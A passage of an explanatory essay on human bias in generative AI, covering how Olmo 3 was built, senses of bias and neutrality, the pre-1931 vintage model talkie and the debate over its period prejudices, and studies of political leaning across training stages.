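# Human bias in generative AI and the claim that algorithms are never neutral

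## How generative models are made, and what bias and neutrality mean

Generative AI is software that learns patterns from a large collection of examples and uses them to produce new text or images. ChatGPT, which writes, and DALL-E, which draws, both use generative models. People wrote the texts and took the photographs that the models learn from, and companies decide which examples to use and how the finished product should behave. Human bias can therefore affect the output in several ways. Discussions of how this happens often include the broader claim that no algorithm is, or could be, neutral.

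The Mexican-Canadian artist Rafael Lozano-Hemmer concluded from more than two decades of work with generative programs that no algorithm is neutral. He learned this partly at an art fair in Miami, where the face detection in one of his works failed to find the rapper Sean Combs, who called it racist. Early face detection relied on contrast with the backdrop, and the backdrop was black. The Guardian's article on his show *Atmospheric Memory*, Gorman's *‘There’s no such thing as a neutral algorithm’* (2023), took its title from his conclusion. At the show, which was at the Powerhouse Museum in Sydney in August 2023, visitors could sit in a booth and talk with a digital version of Charles Babbage, the nineteenth-century computing pioneer, that drew on Babbage's writings and ran on OpenAI's technology.

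Lozano-Hemmer told Gorman that anyone who uses ChatGPT is working with "decisions and prejudices" from the time of coding. Every made object embodies decisions, but a prejudice is a fault, and philosophers and engineers dispute whether decisions always introduce prejudice. "Coding" also describes the making of a face detector better than that of a chatbot. Programmers write very little of a chatbot's output. Most of it results from a long training process, which is where the decisions are made.

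### How a model is made

Most companies disclose little about how they make their models. The Allen Institute for AI, an American research institute, published nearly everything for its Olmo 3 family of models: the data, the code and the intermediate versions. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes what the team did at each step.

The work begins with a training corpus, the collection of texts the model will learn from. The Olmo team started with 252.6 billion documents from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Its filters removed spam and adult sites, pages that were too short, too long or too repetitive, and every page that a language classifier did not recognise as English. That left 38.8 billion documents, and removing duplicates reduced the number to 9.7 billion.

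Another classifier then scored each page for quality, which here meant how closely it resembled four collections of questions, explanations and chatbot conversations. The team trained the classifier on those collections, with a sample of ordinary web text as the contrast. The minutes of a parish council may be worth as much as a forum user's explanation of black holes, but they look much less like the text in those collections. Ettinger and colleagues give an example in which the lowest-scoring 40% of pages are dropped and the top 5% appear seven times in the training data.

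Developers also have to decide how much of each subject to include in the corpus. No one knows the right share of science, religion or sport, so the Olmo 3 team trained many tiny models on different mixtures, tested them, and calculated which mixture should give the best average score. That mixture contained far more science, mathematics and software text than the web does. It depended on what the team wanted the model to be good at. When they weighted the tests towards mathematics, coding or question answering, the procedure returned a mixture that favoured that skill. The emphasis on science also made Olmo 3 slightly worse at general knowledge than it otherwise might have been.

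Pretraining comes next and uses most of the computing power. The model works through the corpus, predicting each token (a word or a piece of a word) from the ones before it. After each batch of predictions, an optimisation procedure adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers inside it, to make the tokens people actually wrote slightly more probable. The larger Olmo 3 model went through about 5.5 trillion tokens over about six weeks. The human choice at this stage is the goal, which is to predict what people wrote rather than what is true. A mistake repeated on a million pages will therefore influence the model more than one page that corrects it. Olmo 3 then had a much shorter run on 100 billion tokens, with a large share of mathematics, code and worked answers, many of them generated by other models.

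The result is a base model, which continues a text fluently but is unreliable as an assistant. Post-training, which covers all the later stages, turns it into a chat model. It usually starts with fine-tuning on example answers, so developers have to choose whose answers the model will imitate. For the version of Olmo 3 that reasons step by step before answering, the team gathered more than two million examples. Other models wrote most of the answers, among them QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, both from Chinese companies. The team then filtered out, among other things, answers whose reasoning contained too many Chinese characters or reflected "Chinese political values". The reason was presumably practical, given where the answers came from. Still, someone had to decide what counted as a Chinese political value, and the listed filters mention no other country's values.

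After learning from examples, the model is trained on preferences. In the classic version, people read two answers to the same question and mark the better one. A reward model learns from these choices, called preference data, to score new answers in the raters' place. Developers choose the raters and write the instructions they follow. The Olmo team used no raters for its reasoning model. For each of 200,000 prompts, it took one answer from a large model and one from a very small model of the same family, and labelled the large model's answer as the better one. Human judgement still shaped the data through the rule about which model to trust, rather than through verdicts on individual answers. Further training rewarded answers that an automatic checker could verify, and for ordinary conversation it used an LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's output. Staff also ran what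 they call "vibe-tests", putting their own questions to the candidate versions to help choose which one to keep.

The last choices come at release, when companies usually add a system prompt, a set of instructions that the model reads before the user's message and that the user rarely sees. They may also add filters that screen what goes into or comes out of the model. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) cites system prompts that Anthropic uses to steer its models away from subjective political questions, and filters such as OpenAI's Moderation API and Meta's Llama Guard. Someone must decide which questions count as political and where refusal should start. A product that refuses awkward requests about one party but answers them about the other is lopsided, even if each refusal looks cautious on its own.

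### Three senses of bias

In statistics, bias is a systematic gap between an estimate and a known true value. Spennemann (2025), in *Draw me a curator*, measured something close to this by comparing 230 images of museum curators generated by ChatGPT-4o with the real profession. Women made up 3.5% of the curators in the images, against 49% to 72% in reality. Ethnic groups other than Caucasian were absent, though they account for 18% to 36% of actual curators, and 79% of the figures were young, against about 27% of actual curators. The real figures for women and ethnicity are ranges because they depend on whose workforce one counts, but the images fall well outside both ranges.

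The same images are biased in a second sense, which concerns how a system portrays or treats groups of people and can be judged without population statistics. *Occupational identities in the age of generative AI*, a study of librarians, reports that gender-neutral prompts to four image and chat systems often produced pictures of white women with glasses and cardigans. Prompts in Brazilian Portuguese tended to give more representative pictures than prompts in American English. Suppose that 80% of a country's librarians are women and that an image model draws women 80% of the time. The model matches the real proportion, but it could still put every woman behind the issue desk and every man in the director's office.

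Bias can also mean a standpoint that someone builds in by choosing what to include and what to leave out. Because of Olmo 3's English filter, for example, the model learns about Indonesia mainly from descriptions written in English. The filter isn't an error, because there is no correct proportion of languages for a corpus, and it need not demean anyone. An archivist gives a collection a standpoint in much the same way by deciding which papers to keep. People who believe that all algorithms are biased often mean it in this sense, while their listeners hear an accusation of the second kind.

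### Preexisting, technical and emergent bias

Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum's 1996 paper *Bias in Computer Systems* divides biases differently, by where they come from. *Minimizing Bias in Computer Systems*, a workshop report by Friedman, Brok and colleagues (1996), summarises the scheme. Under this scheme, a system is biased only if it systematically and unfairly discriminates against some people in favour of others. A systematic error that leads to no unfair outcome doesn't qualify, and neither does a single unfair result. The scheme is therefore closest to the second sense above.

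Preexisting bias comes from society or from the individuals who design a system, and it usually predates the technology. It can enter a system even when everyone involved means well. An AI-generated image of a librarian as a woman in a cardigan is an example, since the stereotype is far older than any image model.

Technical bias comes from the way designers solve a technical problem, including the limits of their tools and the effort to fit human matters into a form that computers can handle. The face detector in Miami is one example. *From job titles to jawlines* (2025) provides a generative one, in which ChatGPT turned an anonymised CV into an image prompt that left the person's gender open, and DALL-E drew a man every time. A portrait has to show somebody, so the change of medium forces a choice that the text had avoided. This constraint explains why a gender appears at all, but explaining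 why it is always male requires preexisting bias, so the types of bias overlap.

Emergent bias appears only in use, typically when a system is used by people or in circumstances that its designers did not have in mind. Friedman and colleagues gave the example of American educational software that rewards competition being used by pupils whose culture prizes cooperation. *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2024) reports a similar effect in an experiment where 118 people from India and the United States wrote with and without an AI assistant's suggestions. The suggestions moved the Indian participants' writing towards Western styles and gave the Americans the larger benefit. A drawing in the paper shows how this might happen. A writer who is about to name Shah Rukh Khan as a favourite celebrity sees "Sylvester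 Stallone" suggested and accepts it. An American user might never notice that the suggestions favour a Western style.

### Four senses of neutrality

"Neutral" is at least as hard to define. Gerald Gaus observed in *Liberal Neutrality: A Compelling and Radical Principle* that most political philosophers seem to know whether they are for or against neutrality, yet there is considerable confusion about what it is. Four meanings matter for AI.

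The most demanding sense of neutrality is value-freedom, which requires that no value judgement go into making a system. Olmo 3 plainly doesn't meet this standard, given the decisions about English, quality and science.

The other three concern taking sides, which is a separate matter. Alan Patten points out in *Liberal Neutrality* that a party can have non-neutral reasons for staying neutral. For example, the United States might stay out of a quarrel between Denmark and Norway to keep Sweden's friendship. It would still be neutral in the quarrel, even though it was acting in its own interest.

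Patten writes about the state and its citizens' ideas of a good life. In his scheme, one can ask for neutrality in a government's intentions, in the policy it adopts, and in that policy's effects. John Rawls had earlier made a related distinction between neutrality of procedure, aim and effect, which *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) applies to AI. With an AI company in the government's place, neutrality of aim means that the company does not intend to favour any group or view. Neutrality of treatment means that the system handles similar requests about different groups or views by the same standard. Neutrality of outcome, which Patten calls neutrality of effects, means that the system's effects do not favour any group or view.

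His example of a playing field shows how the last two can differ. A town opens a field to any group that wants to sign up for a team sport. Softball players and cricketers have the same rights to it. The town has many softball players but only a handful of cricketers, who never manage to get a game together. The town has treated both groups equally, yet the outcome favors the softball players.

These senses also differ in how easy they are to check. Nobody can fully know a decision-maker's intent, as Fisher and colleagues note, and the consequences of an action are uncertain. Outsiders can examine treatment more easily, by sending a model matched requests and comparing the answers.

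A student might ask a chatbot to summarise the war between the Netherlands and the Indonesian republic from 1945 to 1949. The Dutch government called its two big offensives "police actions", while Indonesians call them Dutch military aggression. If the chatbot's maker has no stake in the dispute and has never thought about it, the maker has neutrality of aim. But if the corpus relies heavily on Dutch and other Western accounts, the chatbot may state Dutch casualty figures as fact and present equally well-supported Indonesian figures as claims. It would then lack neutrality of treatment, even though no one intended this.

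The maker hears complaints and adds a rule to the system prompt to count only deaths that appear in written records from the time. The rule applies equally to both sides, but a colonial army keeps more paperwork than a village militia, so the summary still accounts for the Dutch dead far better than for the Indonesian dead, and readers come away with a skewed idea of who suffered. The maker could accept oral testimony for Indonesian deaths and still require documents for Dutch ones. That might bring the outcome closer to balance, but it would hold the two sides to different standards.

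Or suppose a second maker picks the written-records rule because it knows what the rule will do and wants to please Dutch customers. The answers are identical to those under the first maker's rule, so comparing them would not reveal the different aim. None of these versions is value-free, because in each one someone, or the writers of the corpus, had already decided what counts as evidence that a person died.

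## Talkie: a model trained only on text from before 1931

Most current chatbots learned from roughly the same web text, so it is hard to know which of their habits come from that text and which would appear in any language model. One way to find out is to train a model on different text. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) presents one such model, talkie, which has 13 billion parameters and learned from 260 billion tokens of English text published before 1931. Talkie is a vintage model, a language model trained only on text from before a chosen date. When it was released in April 2026, it was the largest vintage model its makers knew of.

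The team also trained a twin model with the same design as talkie and the same amount of computation, but on FineWeb, a collection of modern web pages. The models differ only in their training text, so the text must explain any gap in their scores. The comparison can't show which feature of the text is responsible, because old print differs from the web in its subjects and number of scanning errors as well as its opinions.

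In the team's tests, talkie did about as well as its twin at understanding language and handling numbers, but worse on general knowledge. Leaving out questions that would have made no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap. The team suspects that poor scans and a different mix of subjects explain much of the rest. The tests compared only base models. The download page, talkie-lm's *talkie-1930-13b-base*, offers a chat version of talkie but not of the twin, so comparing the two in conversation would require post-training the twin first.

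### What went into the corpus

The team chose the cutoff date because of copyright, not to mark the end of a historical era. In the United States, works published up to the end of 1930 are now in the public domain, so the team could use them without legal trouble.

The cutoff date is also only an upper limit. Benjamin Breen, a historian who tested talkie before its release, asked 100 separate copies what year it was. He reports in Res Obscura's *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?* that the median answer was around 1860. Asked who was president, talkie sometimes named Herbert Hoover, but one copy named James Buchanan and predicted that Lincoln would succeed him. Breen also asked 70 copies about their age, profession and home. They overwhelmingly described themselves as men, often Londoners, with occupations such as physician, journalist and gentleman. The slogan "an LM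 from 1930" is misleading because talkie mixes about a century of print, and the user's wording can push it towards one decade or another.

The team used mainly English text because its members are native English speakers and felt they needed to know the source documents well to check their work. It lists books, newspapers, periodicals, scientific journals, patents and case law as sources. Unpublished letters are missing. As with Olmo 3's English filter, most descriptions of other countries come from people writing in English. The team says adding other languages is a high priority.

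Some limits on other vintage models are more accidental. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes a collection of 6.7 billion tokens of Polish from before the end of 1918 and models trained on it from scratch. The collection contains none of the newspapers and magazines held by Polona, a Polish digital library, because Polona's server blocked access to the scanned text when the team tried to download it. The models' answers about Polish life in 1900 therefore don't draw on those newspapers.

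All of talkie's text began on paper, so it had to be transcribed using OCR, the automatic conversion of scanned pages to text. Older OCR programs make many mistakes. In a page of *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz* that Levine and colleagues reproduce, the Emerald City has become the "Emerald Cit4", surrounded by stray carets and brackets. The team measured the effect of these mistakes by training models on different transcriptions of the same pre-1931 texts. For the same amount of computation, a model trained on raw OCR achieved only 30% of the performance of one trained on human transcriptions. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70%. Modern transcription models make fewer mistakes, but they sometimes insert modern facts, so the team is building its own OCR system.

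The errors are probably more common in some sources than in others. Older programs work best on clean scans with simple layouts, so they tend to read a well-printed book more accurately than a cheap newspaper set in narrow columns. A talkie-like model would then learn less from a page of the newspaper than from a page of the book. That would be technical bias in Friedman and Nissenbaum's sense if it put some groups of writers at an unfair disadvantage, but the team has not reported results by type of source.

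Facts from after 1930 also leaked in. A library record may give the wrong date, or an old novel may come with a modern introduction. The team trained a classifier to find and remove documents with anachronistic phrases, but it missed some. Talkie can name Franklin D. Roosevelt as president in 1936, list New Deal laws and give some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

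An outside test suggests that the leak is small. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, asked several vintage models about historical events on both sides of their cutoffs. Talkie's chat version gave the right year and correct details for 34.5% of 719 events before its cutoff. For 1,025 later events the figure was 0.0%, or 0.9% when the test ignored the year. Luo and colleagues also traced two leaks in their own model. Some library records date a journal by its first issue, so a volume from the 1960s can pass as a text from before 1913. This error put information about the Civil Rights Act of 1964 into their model. They warn that modern social values could leak in the same way and would be much harder to detect than a date.

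### A modern judge for an old voice

The usual post-training material would have given talkie modern facts and manners, so the team began with instructions and responses extracted from etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides, cookbooks, encyclopedias and similar books. One of the manuals dates from 1859. Breen thinks these sources are why the chat version sounds more late Victorian than 1920s.

Etiquette books contain few examples of someone summarising a document on request, so the team also generated new prompts for tasks like that. Talkie wrote answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, a current model from Anthropic, rated how well they followed the instructions. The team then used a method called direct preference optimisation to make talkie more likely to produce the preferred answers and less likely to produce the rejected ones. Claude's average rating of talkie's answers rose from 2.0 to 3.4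 out of 5. Finally, the team fine-tuned talkie on selected conversations between it and another Claude model.

After training with the AI judge, an earlier version of talkie with 7 billion parameters spoke in listicles, the list format of web articles. Levine and colleagues say that such feedback "inevitably shapes talkie's behavior anachronistically", and they hope to use vintage models as judges in future. Listicles are easy to spot, but it would be harder to notice if Claude's grades had changed what talkie treats as a polite or reasonable opinion, and the team reports no test for that. In *Introducing talkie*, a blog post with the same title as the announcement, the programmer Willison (2026) counts the base model as one trained entirely on licensed or out-of-copyright data, but says the chat model isn't entirely pure.

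Two other teams have tried to keep modern influence out of this stage. The economic historians Göttlich, Loibner and Voth made Ranke-4B, a family of models with cutoffs between 1913 and 1946. They say in *History LLMs* that they both pretrain and fine-tune the models only on texts available before each cutoff. They named the family after Leopold von Ranke, the German historian famous for wanting to show the past as it actually was. But the same article cites a researcher named Ahmad, who warns that such models are never neutral reconstructions, because they depend on which archives survived, which were digitised and which languages dominate.

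Luo and colleagues trained TypewriterLM, a model with 7.24 billion parameters, on 54 billion tokens of text that ends in 1913, the last full year before the First World War. For its post-training, they drew every response from a passage in an old document. A program then rejected any response containing a word that wasn't in the passage, apart from a short list of function words and with some allowance for inflections and scanning errors. For example, a response based on an 1880 passage about bees could not contain the word "ecosystem", because nobody had coined it yet.

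The answers are in period language, but modern models influenced which questions and answers the model was trained on. Claude wrote the questions for the first thousand responses, which people then reviewed. TypewriterLM, fine-tuned on those examples, wrote questions for many more responses, and an LLM judge selected which pairs to keep, leaving 287,860.

The stricter method may make the model less accurate. On the test of historical events, the TypewriterLM version trained on the large set gave the right year and details for 6.2% of events before its cutoff, compared with 34.5% for talkie. But talkie is almost twice as large and learned from a much bigger corpus, so the post-training may account for little of the difference. A fair test would apply both kinds of post-training to the same base model.

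### Whether to filter the prejudices of the period

Some of talkie's answers are openly racist or sexist. *The Archive is Not a Toy*, an essay by Polay, Farr and Jack published on a Canadian history site in July 2026, shows talkie's answer to a user who asked whether it would let a black professor teach its child. Talkie said it would not, because the association would harm the child, and that black professors should teach only black pupils. In another answer, it called women intellectually inferior to men.

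Polay and Jack are doctoral students in history, and Farr is a doctoral student in computer science who works on text recognition for historical documents. They object mainly to presenting such answers as the voice of 1930. The corpus is a subset of published English, probably dominated by white, male and elite writers, and digitisation narrowed it further. A casual user who reads the answer about women may think nearly everyone believed it. Historians have spent decades recovering other views, for instance by using colonial ledgers to map the lives of enslaved people, and a chatbot trained on the most easily obtained texts makes those people once again hard to find.

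The essay also describes a meeting five months before the release, at which Farr asked Levine and Radford what the corpus would include or exclude and how they would acknowledge the gaps. By her account they showed only vague interest, though the announcement thanks her for helpful discussions.

After the release, the team added a second model that screens the conversation. It hides flagged answers behind a notice that they are potentially inappropriate, with a button to show them anyway. Polay and colleagues would prefer a warning that the answer is probably incomplete and reflects a narrow view of the past. They also say the team should have done more in post-training to limit bigoted answers. They report that the team had described such guardrails as putting a "thumb on the scale", and they reply that the choice of texts had already biased the model.

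The fullest argument for leaving the prejudices in comes from a different project. For *TIMECAPSULE*, Grigorian and Yaghoobian (2026) trained a 1.2-billion-parameter model on mostly British texts from 1800 to 1875. Masculine pronouns outnumber feminine ones in its corpus by almost five to one, and India comes up nearly as often as France. Grigorian and Yaghoobian left both imbalances alone, a policy they call "archival honesty". They argue that scholars can't use a model to study imperialism if it refuses to produce imperialist text, and that correcting its bias would falsify the record.

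They support this with a map of fifty words, arranged by how closely the model associates them. In TimeCapsule, "progress" is near "dominion", "conquest" and "empire", while in a modern model it is near "improvement" and "invention". The comparison is only suggestive, because such maps can distort distances and the two models differ in design as well as in training text. Still, a historian of empire would want to follow up associations like these, and modern safety training might weaken them.

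Archival honesty is a good policy for a researcher who knows what is in the archive, but describing the archive accurately is different from describing the period accurately. The five-to-one ratio of pronouns is accurate for the books and reports in the corpus, where parliamentary and legal documents alone make up 37%, but it is little evidence of how often Victorians talked about women. Similarly, talkie's answer about the professor may well be typical of a large body of print. A reader who saw only that answer would not learn that W. E. B. Du Bois, a black professor, published at length against that view in the same period.

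The remark about the scale implies that talkie would have been neutral if the team had left it alone. The team may well have aimed to be neutral, since it did not set out to favour white or male writers. But the model was never value-free, because the team had chosen the cutoff, the language and the etiquette manuals, and had let Claude grade its answers, before anyone discussed guardrails. Since the team used a modern judge to make talkie more helpful, it can't object on principle to modern influence on how talkie handles racism. It could argue that filtering opinions damages historical research more than grading how well talkie follows instructions. That argument is reasonable, but nobody has tested it on talkie.

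The guardrails that critics propose would make talkie more polite but would not add the missing writers to its training data. Polay and colleagues say that the handwritten and multilingual sources needed for anything close to a full archive don't yet exist in machine-readable form, so talkie's team could not simply have downloaded a representative corpus. Their suggestion for a better warning is easier to adopt. Casual users would learn whose views an answer is likely to reflect, and historians could still study the answer unaltered.

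Publishing the corpus would help too, because outsiders could then count who is in it. In an April post that Willison quotes, Levine wrote that the team would publish more about the corpus and do its best to share the data, or at least scripts to reproduce it. Polay and colleagues wrote in July that the team had not released its sources. The team also promised in its announcement a larger model, comparable to OpenAI's GPT-3 of 2020. In mid-September Levine and colleagues still said on their page that they hoped to release it "this summer", and no larger talkie has appeared since.

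### How closely vintage models match period writing

Checking whether a model sounds like the past is difficult, even for specialists, because nobody alive can serve as the standard. Grigorian and Yaghoobian gave two English scholars ten genuine passages from the nineteenth century and ten that TimeCapsule had generated. The scholars mistook the genuine passages for machine writing 45% of the time. One rejected a Dickens passage because it contained the phrase "brick-and-mortar", which he believed dated from the 1990s.

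*Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 866 questions based on 187 English texts from 1831 to 1930. Nearly all of the correct answers come verbatim from period texts. Each question specifies a context. One asks how central Thomas Macaulay, the British politician, was to Western education in India, according to Baman Das Basu, an Indian physician and nationalist who published a history of the subject in 1922. Basu wrote that Indians had themselves led the way, and that the Hindu College existed long before Macaulay's minute on education. One of the wrong answers comes from a British government commission of 1882, which gave Macaulay the credit. Both answers are authentic period writing, so an old-fashioned style won't help a model choose between them.

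The benchmark has two ways of scoring. For models whose inner workings are open, Underwood and colleagues measured the probability the model gave each candidate answer and checked whether the real answer was the most probable. The table gives the percentage of correct choices for talkie's base model, its web twin and a small modern model from China, Qwen 2.5 7B, before and after fine-tuning on period text.

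| Model | Fill-in questions | Passages for a given context | Knowledge and inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie, base model | 39.5 | 24.9 | 44.0 |
| Web twin | 18.2 | 13.6 | 34.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 8.6 | 9.5 | 37.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, fine-tuned on period text | 36.2 | 14.9 | 34.4 |

Talkie beats its twin in every column, with more than twice its score on the fill-in questions. Since the two models differ only in their corpus, this is the clearest evidence that the corpus matters. Part of the effect is due to style, however, because many of the wrong answers are in modern prose, some of it written by language models. A model trained on modern text can score below chance because it assigns modern phrasing a higher probability than the real text. The fine-tuned Qwen model also nearly matches talkie on the fill-in questions, despite its modern pretraining, but it remains well behind on the passages,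 where the answer has to suit a particular writer or publication.

Talkie's post-training also seems to have affected these scores. The chat version does almost as well as the base model on the fill-in questions, but on knowledge and inference it scores 25.1%, compared with the base model's 44.0%.

In the other method, a model writes its own answer, and Claude models compare it with authentic and false ones. Talkie's chat version scores 6.3 on the fill-in questions, against 93.0 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. On the harder tasks, which include writing a passage for a given context or a line of dialogue for a character, it scores 32.9. GPT-4o, a widely used OpenAI model from 2024, scores 26.0, and GPT-5.6 scores 71.7. Genuine period answers average about 90 on this scale. The gap between talkie and the commercial models is weak evidence about the corpus, because those models are far more capable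 overall and the twin was not tested this way. Talkie often fails because it can't handle the instructions.

The commercial models have a different weakness, which is that they exaggerate. They make characters in nineteenth-century novels say "thee" and "thou" where nobody would have, and they make women too pious. A museum that wants a period character for visitors to talk to might still do better with one of them. A historian might instead want, for example, to estimate how ordinary a piece of advice from a 1910 conduct book would have been in earlier decades or in fiction. That requires a model whose probabilities reflect period writing, and Underwood and colleagues think no model they tested is good enough yet. Their benchmark also relies on published texts, so even a perfect score would only show a close match with people who got into print.

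### What a conversation with talkie does to beliefs

Psychologists have found that people tend to think morals have declined, although in repeated surveys people's judgements of their contemporaries have stayed fairly steady. Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026), in *Time Machine Experiments*, tested whether talking to talkie would weaken that belief. They registered their plan in advance, recruited 240 people in the United States and Britain, and randomly assigned each person to use either talkie or GPT-5.5, a modern model from OpenAI.

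Participants first rated, from 1 to 7, how much people today, 20 years ago and about 100 years ago valued being kind, honest, nice and good. They then learned which kind of model they had, chatted with it and played a guessing game. Each participant got four sentences adapted from old opinion polls, such as one about a married woman who takes a paying job although her husband can support her. For each sentence, they had up to three tries to predict whether the model would call the situation good, bad or neither, and what reason it would give. After another chat, they gave their ratings again.

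In the talkie group, the average rating of people 100 years ago fell from 5.49 to 4.66, while the rating of people today hardly changed. Before the conversation, the group rated people today 0.80 points lower than people 100 years ago. Afterwards, it rated them 0.07 points higher. In the GPT-5.5 group, the gap narrowed only from 0.61 points to 0.54. The share who said that people value morality less now than a century ago dropped from 61.2% to 40.5% in the talkie group and from 53.8% to 50.4% in the GPT-5.5 group.

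Random assignment makes it very likely that the choice of model caused the difference, but it doesn't show that the 1930 cutoff did. Talkie is also smaller than GPT-5.5 and writes differently, and its users knew they were talking to a historical model. Yakura and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest talkie's web twin as a closer control.

It is also unclear whether the participants ended up with a more accurate view. The surveys behind the research on moral decline don't go back to 1930. Participants often asked talkie about women, race and homosexuality, where they expected views to differ most from today's, and the answers may have affected how much they thought people valued kindness and honesty. They were rating everyone alive a century ago based on a model whose corpus over-represents people who got into print. Yakura and colleagues warn against treating talkie as a sample of what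 people in 1930 believed, but participants who lowered their ratings did something close to that. Participants gave their second ratings only minutes after the conversation, so nobody knows how long the change lasts.

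## OLMo 3 and seven model pairs: the stage at which political leaning enters

Talkie and its web twin show that a different corpus produces a different model. But chat models also go through post-training, which could strengthen, weaken or reverse what they learned from the corpus. A company that wants to change a chatbot's politics needs to know which training stage they came from, because post-training data is much easier to replace than billions of web pages.

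Two studies seem to disagree about when political leaning enters a model. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, found that models' political stances closely match those in their training data, and that most base models already show this match. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, found that most base models hardly favour one country over another, and that clear preferences appear only after post-training.

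### Left and right in the training data

Ceron and colleagues picked three model families with published training data: Olmo 3, Falcon 2 from the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, and Pythia from the research group EleutherAI. The three pretraining corpora use different datasets, so a lean common to all three can't come from shared files. The team randomly sampled English documents, leaving out code and mathematics. Two language models labelled each document left, right or neutral, based on its vocabulary, the positions it supported and what it left out.

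| Data | Use | Left | Right | Left documents per right one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | Olmo 3, pretraining | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 | Olmo 3, last part of pretraining | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb | Falcon 2, pretraining | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile | Pythia, pretraining | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| Example answers | Olmo 3, post-training | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
| Preference pairs | Olmo 3, post-training | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

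Post-training data contains less political material than pretraining data, but that material is more lopsided. Some of it consists of chatbot answers about stereotypes, inclusion and respect. If a chatbot declines to write a sexist joke, the labelling models may well classify the answer as left-leaning, even though its author was probably just trying to be polite.

The classifier's labels are imperfect. On news articles that people had already rated, it found 75% of the right-leaning ones but only 59% of the left-leaning ones. On web documents from Olmo's corpus, it found 89% and 81%, respectively. Because it misses more left-leaning documents, the true ratios could be higher than those in the table, though false positives could shift them in either direction. About 19 in 20 documents are neutral, so even a low error rate among them would add many documents to the other two columns. The web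 test included no neutral documents, so it doesn't measure how often this happens.

Ceron and colleagues also counted pages from 94 American news outlets. Left-leaning outlets supplied 80% to 86% of the matching pages in the three corpora that list web addresses. This adds less support than it seems to, because the list had 74 left-leaning outlets and only 20 right-leaning ones, and the count covered only pages the classifier had already labelled left or right.

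### From the data to the models

To measure the models' own stances, the team used 239 statements from voting advice websites in seven European countries. One statement proposes free childcare for at least three days a week, and agreeing with it counts as support for a larger welfare state. Each model answered every statement 2,160 times, with varied wording and instructions. From these answers, the team scored each model between -1 and 1 on each of eight policy issues, where 1 means the model always supports the policy.

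The training data received scores on the same issues. Another language model judged which documents supported or opposed each policy, and the team calculated

(supporting − opposing) / (supporting + opposing).

For example, 300 supporting documents and 100 opposing ones give a score of 0.5.

Both the data and the models mostly favoured welfare, environmental protection and minority rights, and opposed free-market economics and spending cuts. The correlation between the two sets of scores, r, averaged 0.88, where 1 is a perfect positive linear relationship and 0 is no linear relationship. For Olmo 3's base model, r was already 0.91 or 0.92, depending on which part of the pretraining data the team used. For the finished chat model and the preference pairs, it was 0.93.

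These figures are less precise than they look, because each r comes from only eight issues and one unusual issue can change it a lot. Falcon 2's r of 0.88 has a 95% confidence interval from 0.46 to 0.98. Pythia's is 0.66, with an interval that includes zero, partly because Pythia gave many invalid answers. The average covers seven comparisons, but five of them involve versions of Olmo 3.

Even with more issues, the correlation couldn't show that a model took its opinions from the particular documents it read. The pretraining corpora resemble one another so closely (their stances correlate at 0.96 on average) that Falcon 2's opinions would probably match Olmo 3's corpus about as well as its own. Ceron and colleagues acknowledge that the correlation doesn't establish cause.

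### Forced choices between countries

Bladon and Bent compared the base and chat versions of seven models. Three came from Western companies: Mistral 7B from France, and Meta's Llama 3 8B and Google's Gemma 4 8B from the United States. The other four were Chinese: Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B, Baichuan 2 7B, 01.AI's Yi 1.5 9B and Zhipu's GLM 4 9B.

The models read short accounts of disputes between two countries. In one, a military aircraft enters another country's airspace and is shot down with its crew. One government blames a navigation error, and the other says the incursion was deliberate. The model must answer A or B when asked which country acted more justifiably, and again when asked which acted less justifiably. Bladon and Bent used 28 pairs of countries and presented each pair in both orders. Their main results come from the 31 of 79 scenarios in which the models usually gave opposite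 answers to the two questions, as they should if a preference is real.

They measured the probability that the model gave to each letter and expressed the result in log-odds:

log-odds = ln(probability of choosing China / probability of choosing the other country)

Log-odds are 0 when the two probabilities are equal, positive when the model favours China, and negative when it favours the other country. Raising e (about 2.718) to the power of the log-odds gives the ordinary odds. Qwen's base model scored -0.15, which gives 0.86, or slightly worse than even odds for China. Its chat model scored +2.91, which gives odds of about 18 to 1, or a probability of about 95%. The log-odds therefore rose by 3.06, which multiplies the odds by about 21. The paper's abstract describes this as an 18-fold shift, but that figure is the chat model's odds rather than the change from the base model.

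Qwen is an extreme case even among the Chinese models:

| Model | Base | Chat | Chat model's odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | -0.15 | +2.91 | 18 to 1 for China |
| Baichuan 2 | -0.25 | +0.17 | 1.2 to 1 for China |
| GLM 4 | -1.47 | -0.10 | 1.1 to 1 against China |
| Yi 1.5 | -0.47 | -0.72 | 2 to 1 against China |

Three of the four Chinese models moved towards China, and all three Western models moved away from it, by 0.72 to 2.04. Bladon and Bent conclude that six of the seven shifted towards their maker's side. This description is loose because the score measures only favour towards China, so a Western model can move to its maker's "side" without favouring its maker's country. Mistral's chat model, for example, disfavoured France when asked in English (-1.46) and favoured it only when asked in French (+0.45).

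The six-out-of-seven result could also be luck. If each model had been equally likely to move either way, 16 of the 128 possible outcomes would be at least this lopsided in either direction. That gives a p-value of 0.125, above the usual threshold of 0.05. A second test that accounts for the size of the shifts gives 0.032, but it is still based on seven small models.

### Leanings that a multiple-choice test can miss

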